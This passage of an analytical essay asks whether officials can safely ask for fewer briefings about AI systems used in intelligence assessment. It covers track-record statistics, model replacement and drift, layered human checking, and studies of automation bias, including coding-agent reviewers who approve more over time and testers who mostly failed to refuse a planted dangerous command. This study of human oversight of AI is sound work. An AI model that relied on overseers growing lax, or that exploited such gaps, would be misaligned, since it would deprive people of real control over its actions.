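| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |

Suppose an official has used a system 50 times and remembers no mistakes, but only ten of the 50 judgements were ever resolved. The evidence supports only the first row of the table, though the official may feel entitled to the second. The lack of complaints about the other 40 judgements does not confirm that they were correct.

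In the invented example in the previous section, a briefing stopped being worthwhile once the chance of error fell below 1.25 per cent for a potential loss of 1,000, or 0.125 per cent for a loss of 10,000. An official who starts with no view of the error rate would need about 80 correct uses to bring the expected rate down to the first threshold. At one AI-enriched assessment a week, that takes a year and a half if the outcome of every judgement becomes known, and nearly eight years if one in five does. The second threshold requires about 800 correct uses, or 15 years if every outcome is known. Experience could therefore justify an official in relaxing about fairly ordinary decisions, but hardly about the gravest ones, which the expert briefings were meant for.

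All of this assumes that the uses are independent. Fifty assessments of the same network of false accounts are closer to one test than to 50. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can make an assessor far too confident as clean results accumulate. If the assessor doubts the assumption, confidence rises for a while and then falls towards zero, even though the system has still not failed. It falls because a very long clean run may suggest that the tests were much alike rather than that the system is good.

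Rare failures are harder still to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for a period t₀ without failing, watched by someone who began with no view of its reliability. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further period t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After three years without failure, the chance of a fourth failure-free year is three in four, and the chance of three more is only one in two. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so hardly any individual user would ever meet a particular one of them.

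This argument is less damaging to AI-enriched intelligence than it may appear. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about equipment such as flight controls, which may be required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, a standard nobody expects of an intelligence assessment. They accept that past performance can support accurate predictions when the target is modest, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that even sympathetic readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit for all systems. An official could in principle learn from experience that a classifier is right nine times in ten, but not that it will never make a mistake that leads a government to blame the wrong state for an attack.

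The best reply on behalf of the premise is that institutions can keep scores that individuals cannot. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, showed that this is practical. They studied internal versions of reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, and two outside experts determined what had happened. In 94 per cent of the 1,514 forecasts scored, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent. The scores also showed a pattern of excessive caution that no single reader could have noticed, and it was strongest on harder and more important questions. When the analysts thought an event was likely, it happened even more often than they had said. By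 adjusting the numbers after the fact, Mandel and Barnes reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

A minister reading one assessment a week would need 29 years to read 1,514. An institution could build a record of that size on an AI system much faster, and more easily than the Canadians did. Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom measure their own accuracy, partly because analysts rarely use numerical probabilities and partly because nobody routinely tracks outcomes. A classifier removes the first obstacle because it produces a number every time.

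The second obstacle remains. Only 1,562 (40 per cent) of the 3,881 judgements that Mandel and Barnes began with were forecasts with both a numerical probability and a clear outcome. About a quarter were explanations of past or current events, such as who set up a network of false accounts and why, and the study did not score these. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* argues that intelligence organisations can and should score judgements about existing affairs as well as predictions. Some judgements about existing affairs are resolved when documents leak or somebody defects, but the questions on which a score would be most useful to a minister may take the longest to resolve.

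Scores for forecasts are less trustworthy when someone has to infer the probabilities afterwards. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* examines an American study in which people read prose reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. These estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so the scores may partly have reflected the readers' judgment instead of the reports'. An AI system's output should therefore be recorded as a number before an analyst puts it into words.

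The finished reports also left out the Canadian numbers, so their readers never saw them. An institution could hold excellent evidence about a system while the official who relies on it grows comfortable for unrelated reasons. Scores can justify the official's confidence only if somebody tells the official what they are, which is itself a form of assurance. The reply therefore supports the premise if officials ask for fewer briefings because they have seen the results, but not if they do so because they have used the product for a while and nothing seems to have gone wrong.

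### The reliability officials have seen carries over to the next decision

Relying on a track record means assuming that the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter, and without that assumption all experience would be useless. The important question is how much of a record still applies after a particular change.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give a worked answer for self-driving cars. They observe that assessors tend to either reuse an old record in full or discard it, and look for a defensible position in between. In their example, a car has driven through a city in winter without failing and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to know how confident to be that the car will fail in fewer than one in a thousand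 driving situations.

They calculate the lowest level of confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. It is 84.4 per cent with 200 failure-free situations in summer and no winter record, and rises to 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter situations added. About 120 more failure-free summer situations would have raised it by the same amount. More winter driving would add very little, because the result levels off at a ceiling that depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including about how alike the two seasons are.

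The ratio is specific to their example and would differ for an intelligence system. It is still instructive because the example involves such a mild change. The car, its software and the streets stay the same, and the conditions probably improve. If an official's 50 correct uses shrank in the same proportion, they would count as six, and the upper bound on the error rate would rise from 6 per cent to 39 per cent.

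Replacing the model is more drastic than a change of season, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be than the old one. They see no way to become confident in the repair except to run the software for a long time without trouble. Retraining a machine learning model is riskier in this respect than repairing one line of code, because it can alter the model's answers to almost any question. The new model may well be better on average, and an official may never learn that anyone has replaced the old one.

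What officials correctly learn about one system can mislead them about its replacement. Mandel and Barnes point out that readers who know a source is too cautious may mentally adjust its forecasts, and will keep adjusting them after the source has corrected itself unless someone tells them. Similarly, an official may have learned that "likely" from one system usually means "almost certain". If the official reads "likely" the same way from a successor that uses the word accurately, they will over-trust its forecasts.

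A system can also get worse without anyone changing it, as the world drifts away from its training data. For example, people who post false election material change platforms, languages and slang. The decline may be gradual and cause no obvious failure, so the official could keep growing more comfortable with the system while its accuracy falls.

A good record on one kind of question may not count for much on a new kind. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar enough to building a fly-by-wire system for success with one to count towards the other, and they conclude that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity. Intelligence has the same problem, especially in high-stakes decisions, which tend to come out of unusual events. A classifier may sort routine propaganda for three years before it has to assess a suspected attack on election infrastructure.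 That is when the official most needs to rely on it, but its record comes mostly from easier cases.

All the calculations above assume that the next case comes from the same sort of process as the earlier ones. Deception can break that assumption, because an adversary can choose the next case. A foreign intelligence service that finds out what a classifier looks for can hide those signs or plant them on somebody else. It has more reason to do this once it knows that ministers act on the output, so a long record of success may make an attack more likely. Hughes and colleagues left tampering and adversarial attack outside the scope of their study, so their prediction about falling demand does not account for either.

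Everyday chatbot use resembles the next decision less than any of these cases does. A minister who asks a chatbot to shorten a speech can judge the result by reading it, but cannot judge in that way whether a classified system is right to attribute false accounts to a foreign state. Hughes and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which officials disregard one system because a different one has failed in public.

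Experience with chatbots is sometimes relevant. An official who has caught one inventing a quotation has learned that large language models can make things up, which is a reason to ask more questions when a similar model has helped draft an assessment.

Engineers answer much of this by extending trust in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the example of a new aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had by then made more than 62 million flights, but flight tests before certification might amount to only about a thousand, far too few to establish that the type will be safe for its whole working life. Regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months and the few aircraft that will fly in them. If those months go well, the longer record supports the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

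An intelligence organisation could treat a classifier in the same way. A good record on one kind of question would justify lighter assurance for the next few decisions of that kind, and then for somewhat weightier ones. A decline in briefings could then be reasonable, but only for one version of one system used for one type of question, and briefings would increase again whenever any of these changed. Staged trust also works only if failures come to light during each stage, and a false attribution, unlike an aircraft crash, can go unnoticed for years.

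### Analysts and accreditors still check, so the official need not

When officials such as the defence secretary hear that an aircraft has entered British airspace, they want to know whose it is and where it is going. Asking how the radar processes its signals would waste time. Modern government would be impossible if ministers had to understand every instrument behind every report, and specialists are better at finding technical faults than a minister with little time.

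British practice already assigns the work this way. Hughes and colleagues say that the analysts who produce an assessment remain responsible for evaluating an AI system's accuracy and error rates, while decision-makers trust the process and are expected to take the final confidence rating at face value. The Canadian results suggest that such a process can work very well. Managers reviewed the analysts' forecasts and other experts commented on the drafts, so Mandel and Barnes regard the forecasts as products of the organisation rather than of individuals. Their study cannot separate the reviewers' contribution from the analysts', but the resulting forecasts deserved considerable trust.

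On this view, the briefings were always a temporary measure. They gave officials information that should have reached them already digested, and once the layers beneath them were working properly, officials could go back to asking about the aircraft rather than the radar. This is probably the best reason to think a fall in demand could be healthy, and unlike the argument from experience, it does not depend on ministers learning anything about AI.

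The comparison with radar is weak because people trust radar on the basis of checks that have existed for decades. Engineers know how radar fails, operators compare it with other sensors every day, and a detection can be checked against whether an aircraft is there. An AI system used in intelligence may have none of these checks. The accreditors the argument refers to did not yet exist in 2024.

The analysts exist, but they may not be able to do what the argument requires. Hughes and colleagues observe that checking outputs by hand could use up the time the system saves, and that spotting an irrelevant answer depends on the analyst's knowledge of the subject exceeding the model's, which "may not always be guaranteed". Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, say it is still unclear how analysts use the information about uncertainty that AI systems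 provide, or how it affects their trust, so officials may be wrong to assume that analysts have taken it into account.

Each person who handles the intelligence may also assume that another has checked it. If an accreditor, an analyst and an official each independently catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them, 0.8 per cent of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each relaxes because the other two are there, and catches only 40 per cent, 21.6 per cent get through (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Three people who rely on each other can therefore do slightly worse than one careful checker working alone, who would miss 20 per cent.

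The checks are unlikely to be independent. Engineers have tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different occasions. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helps much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. The same may well be true of people. Suppose that three checkers all catch the easy half of errors, but each catches only 60 per cent of the hard half. Each checker still catches 80 per cent overall, but 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 3.2 per cent, of errors get past all three, which is four times the share if their errors were independent. A well-made forgery might be one of these hard errors, since one that fools a classifier would probably also fool the analyst.

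These invented figures illustrate what could happen but don't measure how often it does. The Iraq assessments, which went through several layers of experienced people, are at least a reminder that it can happen.

Less demand from officials may also make the other layers worse. Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes. In a well-known study by Philip Tetlock, political experts were overconfident, and the best forecasters among them explained only about 20 per cent. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts may have done better because they have to defend their work to several sceptical audiences, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that their forecasts would remain anonymous. They did not test this explanation, though they cite experiments in which having to justify a judgement reduced overconfidence. If they are right, hard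 questions from officials are one of the reasons that analysts' work deserves trust, and analysts may become less careful over time if officials stop asking them.

A defender of the division of labour can accept all this and still say that the official need not understand the system. The official does need to know whether somebody has checked this version of it, for this kind of question, recently enough. That takes one sentence in a document or one question in a meeting. The defence secretary does not ask how the radar works, but would expect to be told if it had been replaced the week before and nobody had tested the new one. Division of labour can therefore justify officials in no longer asking for the technical explanation, but it gives them no reason to stop asking whether the system has been checked.

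## How checking declines as a system proves reliable

An official with good evidence about a system could still check it too little, because how much people check depends on more than evidence. In experiments, people also check less when a machine has behaved the same way for a while and when they have other work to do, though neither is a reason to think the machine is right.

### Steady machines and busy people

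Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

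After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changeable one. The steady condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so people relaxing around good machines does not fully explain the result. Changing performance probably gives people a reason to keep checking.

Workload also mattered. When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine was steady or changeable. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here, since someone with three jobs cannot watch everything. But the people with the changeable routine had the same three jobs and caught more failures. The others could have caught more too, unless the extra monitoring made steering or fuel management worse.

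A minister is at least as busy as these participants, but reads a document and then decides, rather than watching gauges for two hours. Better evidence for that kind of work comes from *Automation bias and verification complexity*, in which Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from health care and from research on how people work with machines. They found automation bias even in people who had only one task. The task was typically a diagnosis, and the system's answer was complicated to verify. They concluded that the bias is associated with the mental load of a decision and does not require several tasks at once. They also warned that the literature was fragmented, and that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

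Judging who set up a network of false accounts is more like making a diagnosis than watching a gauge, and a minister who wanted to verify the answer would have to commission new work. A light workload might therefore not be enough to protect against the bias.

Finished intelligence also hides changes in a system's reliability. A classifier's accuracy may swing from month to month as a foreign state changes its methods, but the minister still receives a document in the same format, with the same seven yardstick terms. In the 1993 study, the routine whose reliability varied kept people alert because they could see its failures, but a minister may not see a classifier's failures.

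### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

A better system makes fewer mistakes, so people who check it find fewer. If they respond by checking less, each remaining mistake becomes more likely to get through. This is the reliability paradox. A better system can still let fewer mistakes through overall, as these invented figures show.

| | Errors per 1,000 judgements | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors missed |
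|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, careful checking | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| New system, careful checking | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| New system, relaxed checking | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| New system, no checking | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |

With relaxed checking, an error in the new system is three times as likely to get through as an error in the old one was (60 per cent against 20 per cent), but fewer errors get through in total (12 per thousand judgements instead of 20). Decisions can therefore improve even as people become careless. If checking stops altogether, officials act on 20 wrong judgements per thousand, as many as before, and the only gain is the effort saved.

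It is sensible to check somewhat less as errors become rarer, because each check is worth less. But people who do so cannot easily tell when they have cut back too far.

Officials learn about a system mainly from the errors that are found, and less checking finds fewer of them. Between the first and third rows of the table, the true error rate falls to a fifth, but the number of errors people notice falls to a tenth, from 80 to 8. An official who judged the system by its known errors would think it had improved tenfold rather than fivefold. That impression would seem to justify even less checking, which would reveal even fewer errors. In the last row, nobody notices any errors, so the system appears to have a perfect record. Intelligence is especially exposed to this cycle because an error that nobody catches at the time may never surface.

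The table also gives every error the same weight. If the improvement removed the obvious mistakes, the 20 that remain are the subtle ones, and people will catch fewer of them even if they look as hard as before. Ministers may also use a system for more important decisions once they trust it. If the 12 missed errors do twice as much harm on average as the old 20 did, the government is worse off than before the improvement.

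### Programmers and their coding agents

Some of the fullest records of how people supervise AI over several months come from programming, where AI agents write code and people approve it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes that agents proposed to public software projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 per cent in people's earlier reviews to 36.8 per cent in their later ones. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28 per cent became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

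General leniency does not explain the shift, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June. The agents' changes did not get shorter either. Workload may have played a part, since the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because reviewers had longer queues.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers inspected less after repeated good experiences. They reason that reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were good would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before. This is doubtful, because a reviewer who rightly expects fewer errors has good reason to look less closely. Comments are also a poor measure of how closely reviewers look, because people often comment on things they want changed. If the code improved, approvals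 would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers still read every line.

Yu and colleagues' better argument is that approval rose with the number of agent changes a person had reviewed, and hardly at all with the date. Improvements to the agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. But they estimated this separately for each reviewer, sometimes from as few as ten reviews, and reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that all four of the main agents received updates during 2025.

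They recorded people growing more accepting and raising fewer queries, but even with 11,429 reviews they could not establish whether the change was justified. The pattern is very close to what Hughes and colleagues predicted for officials.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests that supervision does not simply shrink as users gain experience. Anthropic's researchers analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But over the same range, interruptions also rose, from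 about 5 to about 9 per cent of the agent's work steps.

Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and counting only approvals would have missed it. But the rise in interruptions does not show that users interrupt at the right moments. Some may stop the agent because they have changed their minds. People whose agents did something disastrous may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving mostly satisfied users in the experienced group. Anthropic notes that Claude Code requires approval of every action by default, so part of the shift may come from people changing the settings to suit their preferences.

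Six months later, the company published results from a test that used a seeded error, a known mistake planted to see whether people catch it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the organisers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

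Habituation probably explains this fall, though testers who click quickly also see more requests, which may account for some of the difference. Better code cannot explain it, because the command was dangerous whenever it appeared. Even early on, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so repetition caused only part of the failure. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would harm nobody, so an engineer working on their own company's systems might well do better. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check.

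Ordinary users seem to save their attention for larger choices. Anthropic reports that they reject only 3 per cent of requests to run individual commands but 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. An intelligence assessment is more like a plan than like one of dozens of commands in a day, so the test probably overstates how quickly ministers would become careless. But once AI has contributed to nearly every assessment, ministers could pay about as much attention to a line disclosing its use as users pay to individual commands.

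Ministers are also less able than programmers to notice problems as they arise. Programmers can watch an agent work, see a test fail and interrupt it. A minister sees the finished product when most of the work is over, and may find nothing in it that prompts a question. Analysts are closer to the programmers' position, so the coding studies are probably a better guide to analysts than to ministers.

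### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, studied people who ask an AI system a question and receive an answer, a situation closer to a minister's. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they define "cognitive surrender" as adopting the system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest.

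Their experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people first think it costs 10p.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the questionnaire. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those who could consult the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

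Access to the chatbot also raised people's average self-rated confidence, from 65.3 out of 100 among those working alone to 77.0. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had faced more wrong answers. If half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, access to it raised people's share of correct answers only from 45.8 to about 51 per cent. Similarly, AI could improve an official's decisions a little while the official's trust in it rose far more than the improvement warranted.

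The participants may have trusted the chatbot because earlier ones had earned that trust, rather than out of laziness. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The participants had little reason to suspect that this chatbot had instructions to mislead them, and an ordinary one would probably have solved most of the puzzles. Their trust was misplaced here, as they could have discovered by doing the arithmetic. A minister would be in a similar position if someone replaced a familiar model with a worse one without saying so, but would usually have no simple calculation that could reveal the errors.

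Time pressure lowered accuracy whether or not the chatbot was right. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit reduced the share of correct answers from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered rewards for correct answers and gave feedback on each puzzle. Performance improved, but wrong answers from the chatbot still made people less accurate. This weakens the argument that officials will learn a system's limits by using it, because few ministers get such prompt feedback.

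People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so it may partly reflect how people had just used the chatbot.

The chatbot presented its wrong answers confidently. Shaw and Nave expect people to surrender most readily to fluent, confident text, but they did not compare confident answers with hesitant ones. Their results therefore do not show how much of the effect came from the answers' style and how much from people's existing trust in AI.

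In an intelligence report, a muddled paragraph can be a sign that its author was unsure, but a language model can write equally clear paragraphs from strong and weak evidence. The Probability Yardstick and the confidence rating give some protection because they state the uncertainty separately from the prose. They give less protection if the model that drafts a key judgement also proposes the yardstick term and the analyst leaves it unchanged.

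The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, and the experiments did not follow anyone's checking over months of use. Their percentages should not be applied to ministers, who have more at stake and advisers to warn them. But seniority probably doesn't make people immune to the extra confidence that an AI system's answer seems to bring. Kahn and colleagues point out that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

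### Silence and deference in groups

Ministers often decide in groups, which should notice more problems than one person would, but this helps much less if each member takes the others' silence as a sign that all is well. For example, a committee might have relied on a classifier for a year without any known mistake, and nobody asks about it any more. One member wonders whether the model has changed, sees six colleagues who look unworried, assumes they know something and keeps quiet. Some of the six may be doing the same. If so, demand for assurance has fallen to nothing, although several members would privately like some.

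People also defer to whoever seems to understand the technology, and in the 2024 exercise the technical experts led the discussion. This saves time and is often right, but it can make a group worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a specialist has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that an AI-enriched judgement is unsound, and each of four colleagues has a 30 per cent chance. If all five consider it independently and say what they think, the chance that at least one raises the problem is about 90 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.7⁴), compared with 60 per cent if the four leave it to the specialist.

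The calculation leaves out the false alarms that five outspoken people would raise, and it assumes that their oversights are unrelated. That assumption is more reasonable for people with different backgrounds. A specialist may know how often the classifier mistakes satire for propaganda, while a former ambassador may know that the supposed sponsor had no reason to interfere in that election. If the conversation is all about recall and training data, the ambassador may never mention the lack of motive.

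These group effects are closer to ministers' work than flight simulators and puzzles are, but the evidence for them is thinner. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether the quieter officials had noticed anything the experts missed. An expert briefing would help the group if the specialist giving it explained enough for everyone to join in. Otherwise, it might only give the others one more person to defer to.

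## Experiments on automation bias in national security tasks

A handful of experiments have asked people to make military or security judgements with advice from an AI system, which is more like government work than programming or solving puzzles. Their results differ on whether people rely on AI too much or too little, partly because the experiments measured different things.

### Friend or enemy

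Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's by comparing features such as the wings and tail with a guide. They first did five untimed practice rounds and were told after each whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or wholly hidden. The first five test rounds were easier than the last five.

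After most answers in the test rounds, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

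Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts people about half the time, however good they are, so participants gave way in up to 46 per cent of disagreements. They had little reason to trust their own judgement, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance. It is not foolish for someone who cannot do a task to listen to a well-tested adviser.

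The main finding concerns what participants already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored them on knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (how much they had heard or read about AI) and experience (programming, and use of applications they recognised as AI), then estimated how often people at each level changed their answers after advice from an AI.

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
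|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They call this a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. In their account, people who know the least about AI are too wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know the most rely on it about the right amount.

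The table only partly supports that claim. It counts changes of mind after both right and wrong advice, so it shows that reliance rises and falls, but not that the people at the peak made more mistakes.

The position of the peak is also uncertain. In the combined model, a score of x on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289x − 1.547x²

Modelled reliance peaks at a background score of about 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so according to the model nearly everyone was still on the rising side of the curve. The raw averages peak lower, near the mean score of 0.22. The fall to 16 per cent also appears to be an extrapolation, because the formula gives that figure at a score of 1 and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 it gives about 19 per cent, roughly the same as for people with no background. The evidence that reliance rises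 with a little background is therefore stronger than the evidence that it falls below its initial level with a lot of background.

### Comfortable but not expert

Of the three measures, familiarity is closest to what Hughes and colleagues expect officials to acquire, and it shows the largest rise, from 19 to 29 per cent. A minister could score highly on familiarity just by following the news. If officials behaved like these participants, those who were merely used to AI would change their minds on AI advice more readily than those who had hardly encountered it, even though the advice was no better.

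People with more background in AI also seem to have judged better when to change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly in practice, and at the changes they made that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. About half of these changes were corrections among participants with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. An official who is only familiar with AI might rely on it more without being much better at judging when to do so.

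Participants with above-average trust in AI followed the well-tested algorithm substantially more often than the untested one, while those with below-average trust took little notice of whether the algorithm had been tested. This result is more encouraging for anyone who wants officials to keep using assurance, because comfort may make people more responsive to evidence about a system, provided they receive it. Everyone in the experiment saw the sentence about testing, but comfortable officials could decline an optional briefing.

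Across the whole sample, describing the AI as extensively tested raised reliance on it by only 1.7 percentage points. The description was also misleading, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the algorithm described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. Participants had no way to discover this, and an official who hears that a classifier has passed its tests usually cannot check its accuracy either.

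### The West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

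To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often people changed their answer to match a wrong AI recommendation in the easier trials. The public did so in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between the groups, gives rates of 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. The two pairs of figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The first pair appears to count every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, while the model uses only trials with wrong advice.

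The table below reconstructs both, assuming that half the advice was wrong. Wrong advice can overturn an answer only if the answer was right to begin with, so the last row also depends on how accurate the first answers were. They are assumed to be as accurate as in the practice rounds, where the public got 52 per cent right and the cadets 77 per cent.

| Trials counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
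| All easy trials with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Those with wrong advice | 143 of about 796 (18%) | 20 of about 258 (8%) |
| Those with wrong advice after a right first answer | 143 of about 414 (35%) | 20 of about 199 (10%) |

The last row roughly estimates the most useful measure, how often bad advice leads people to abandon a sound judgement. The cadets look even better on this measure. But they made only 20 such errors between them, so their true rate is uncertain, and the model's 95 per cent confidence interval for it runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

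It is much less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that training helped, as does the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). But people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were better at the task before any adviser was introduced, and people who are good at a task need advice less. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, though five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. The model also found no link between a person's background in AI and their errors, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

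The comparison also spans three years in which chatbots became common, so young people tested in 2025 might have done better or worse than those tested in 2022. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that the pictures had not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. That reply is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that modest differences in familiarity are associated with differences in reliance. The public sample also came from nine countries, and 57 per cent of it was female, compared with 28 per cent of the cadets.

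Two smaller results bear more directly on assurance. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). These rates are about half of what the study's summary tables imply, for no stated reason, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact figures. The label did not reflect the adviser's actual accuracy, but the cadets did at least adjust to what they had been told about the system.

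The cadets also scored slightly higher than the public on general trust in AI, and more of them found it exciting, but they were more worried about its dangers and more sceptical that it is more accurate than people. A survey that found ministers becoming enthusiastic about AI would therefore be weak evidence that they had become complacent.

### A misleading figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that algorithm aversion was about equally common among the public (45.1 per cent of trials) and the cadets (44.4 per cent). The counts do not support their conclusion that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice makes them no readier to accept good advice.

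The percentages represent 718 public trials and 229 cadet trials. If half the advice was right, only about 796 public trials and 258 cadet trials contained correct advice, so "aversion" occurred in roughly nine out of ten of them. If every case involved someone who was wrong, heard the right answer and refused it, then at least nine in ten first answers in those trials would have been wrong. Yet these were the easier rounds, and the groups got 52 and 77 per cent right in practice. The counts must include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who sensibly kept it.

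On this measure, a participant who identified every aircraft correctly and ignored all wrong advice would score zero for automation bias and about 50 per cent for algorithm aversion, the highest possible score. Rates of 44 and 45 per cent mainly show that people seldom changed their answers. They do not show that people distrusted the machine, or support the study's further claim that distrust was more common than over-reliance.

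A proper rate would cover only trials in which people were wrong at first and then received correct advice. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, that leaves roughly 380 trials for the public and 60 for the cadets. The cadets may well have been less averse than the public, but 60 trials would give only a rough estimate. The study acknowledges that its measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

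### When the decision is whether to kill

Misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft in a survey has no consequences. Experiments that raise the apparent stakes suggest that doing so makes people more cautious about AI, at least when it recommends harm.

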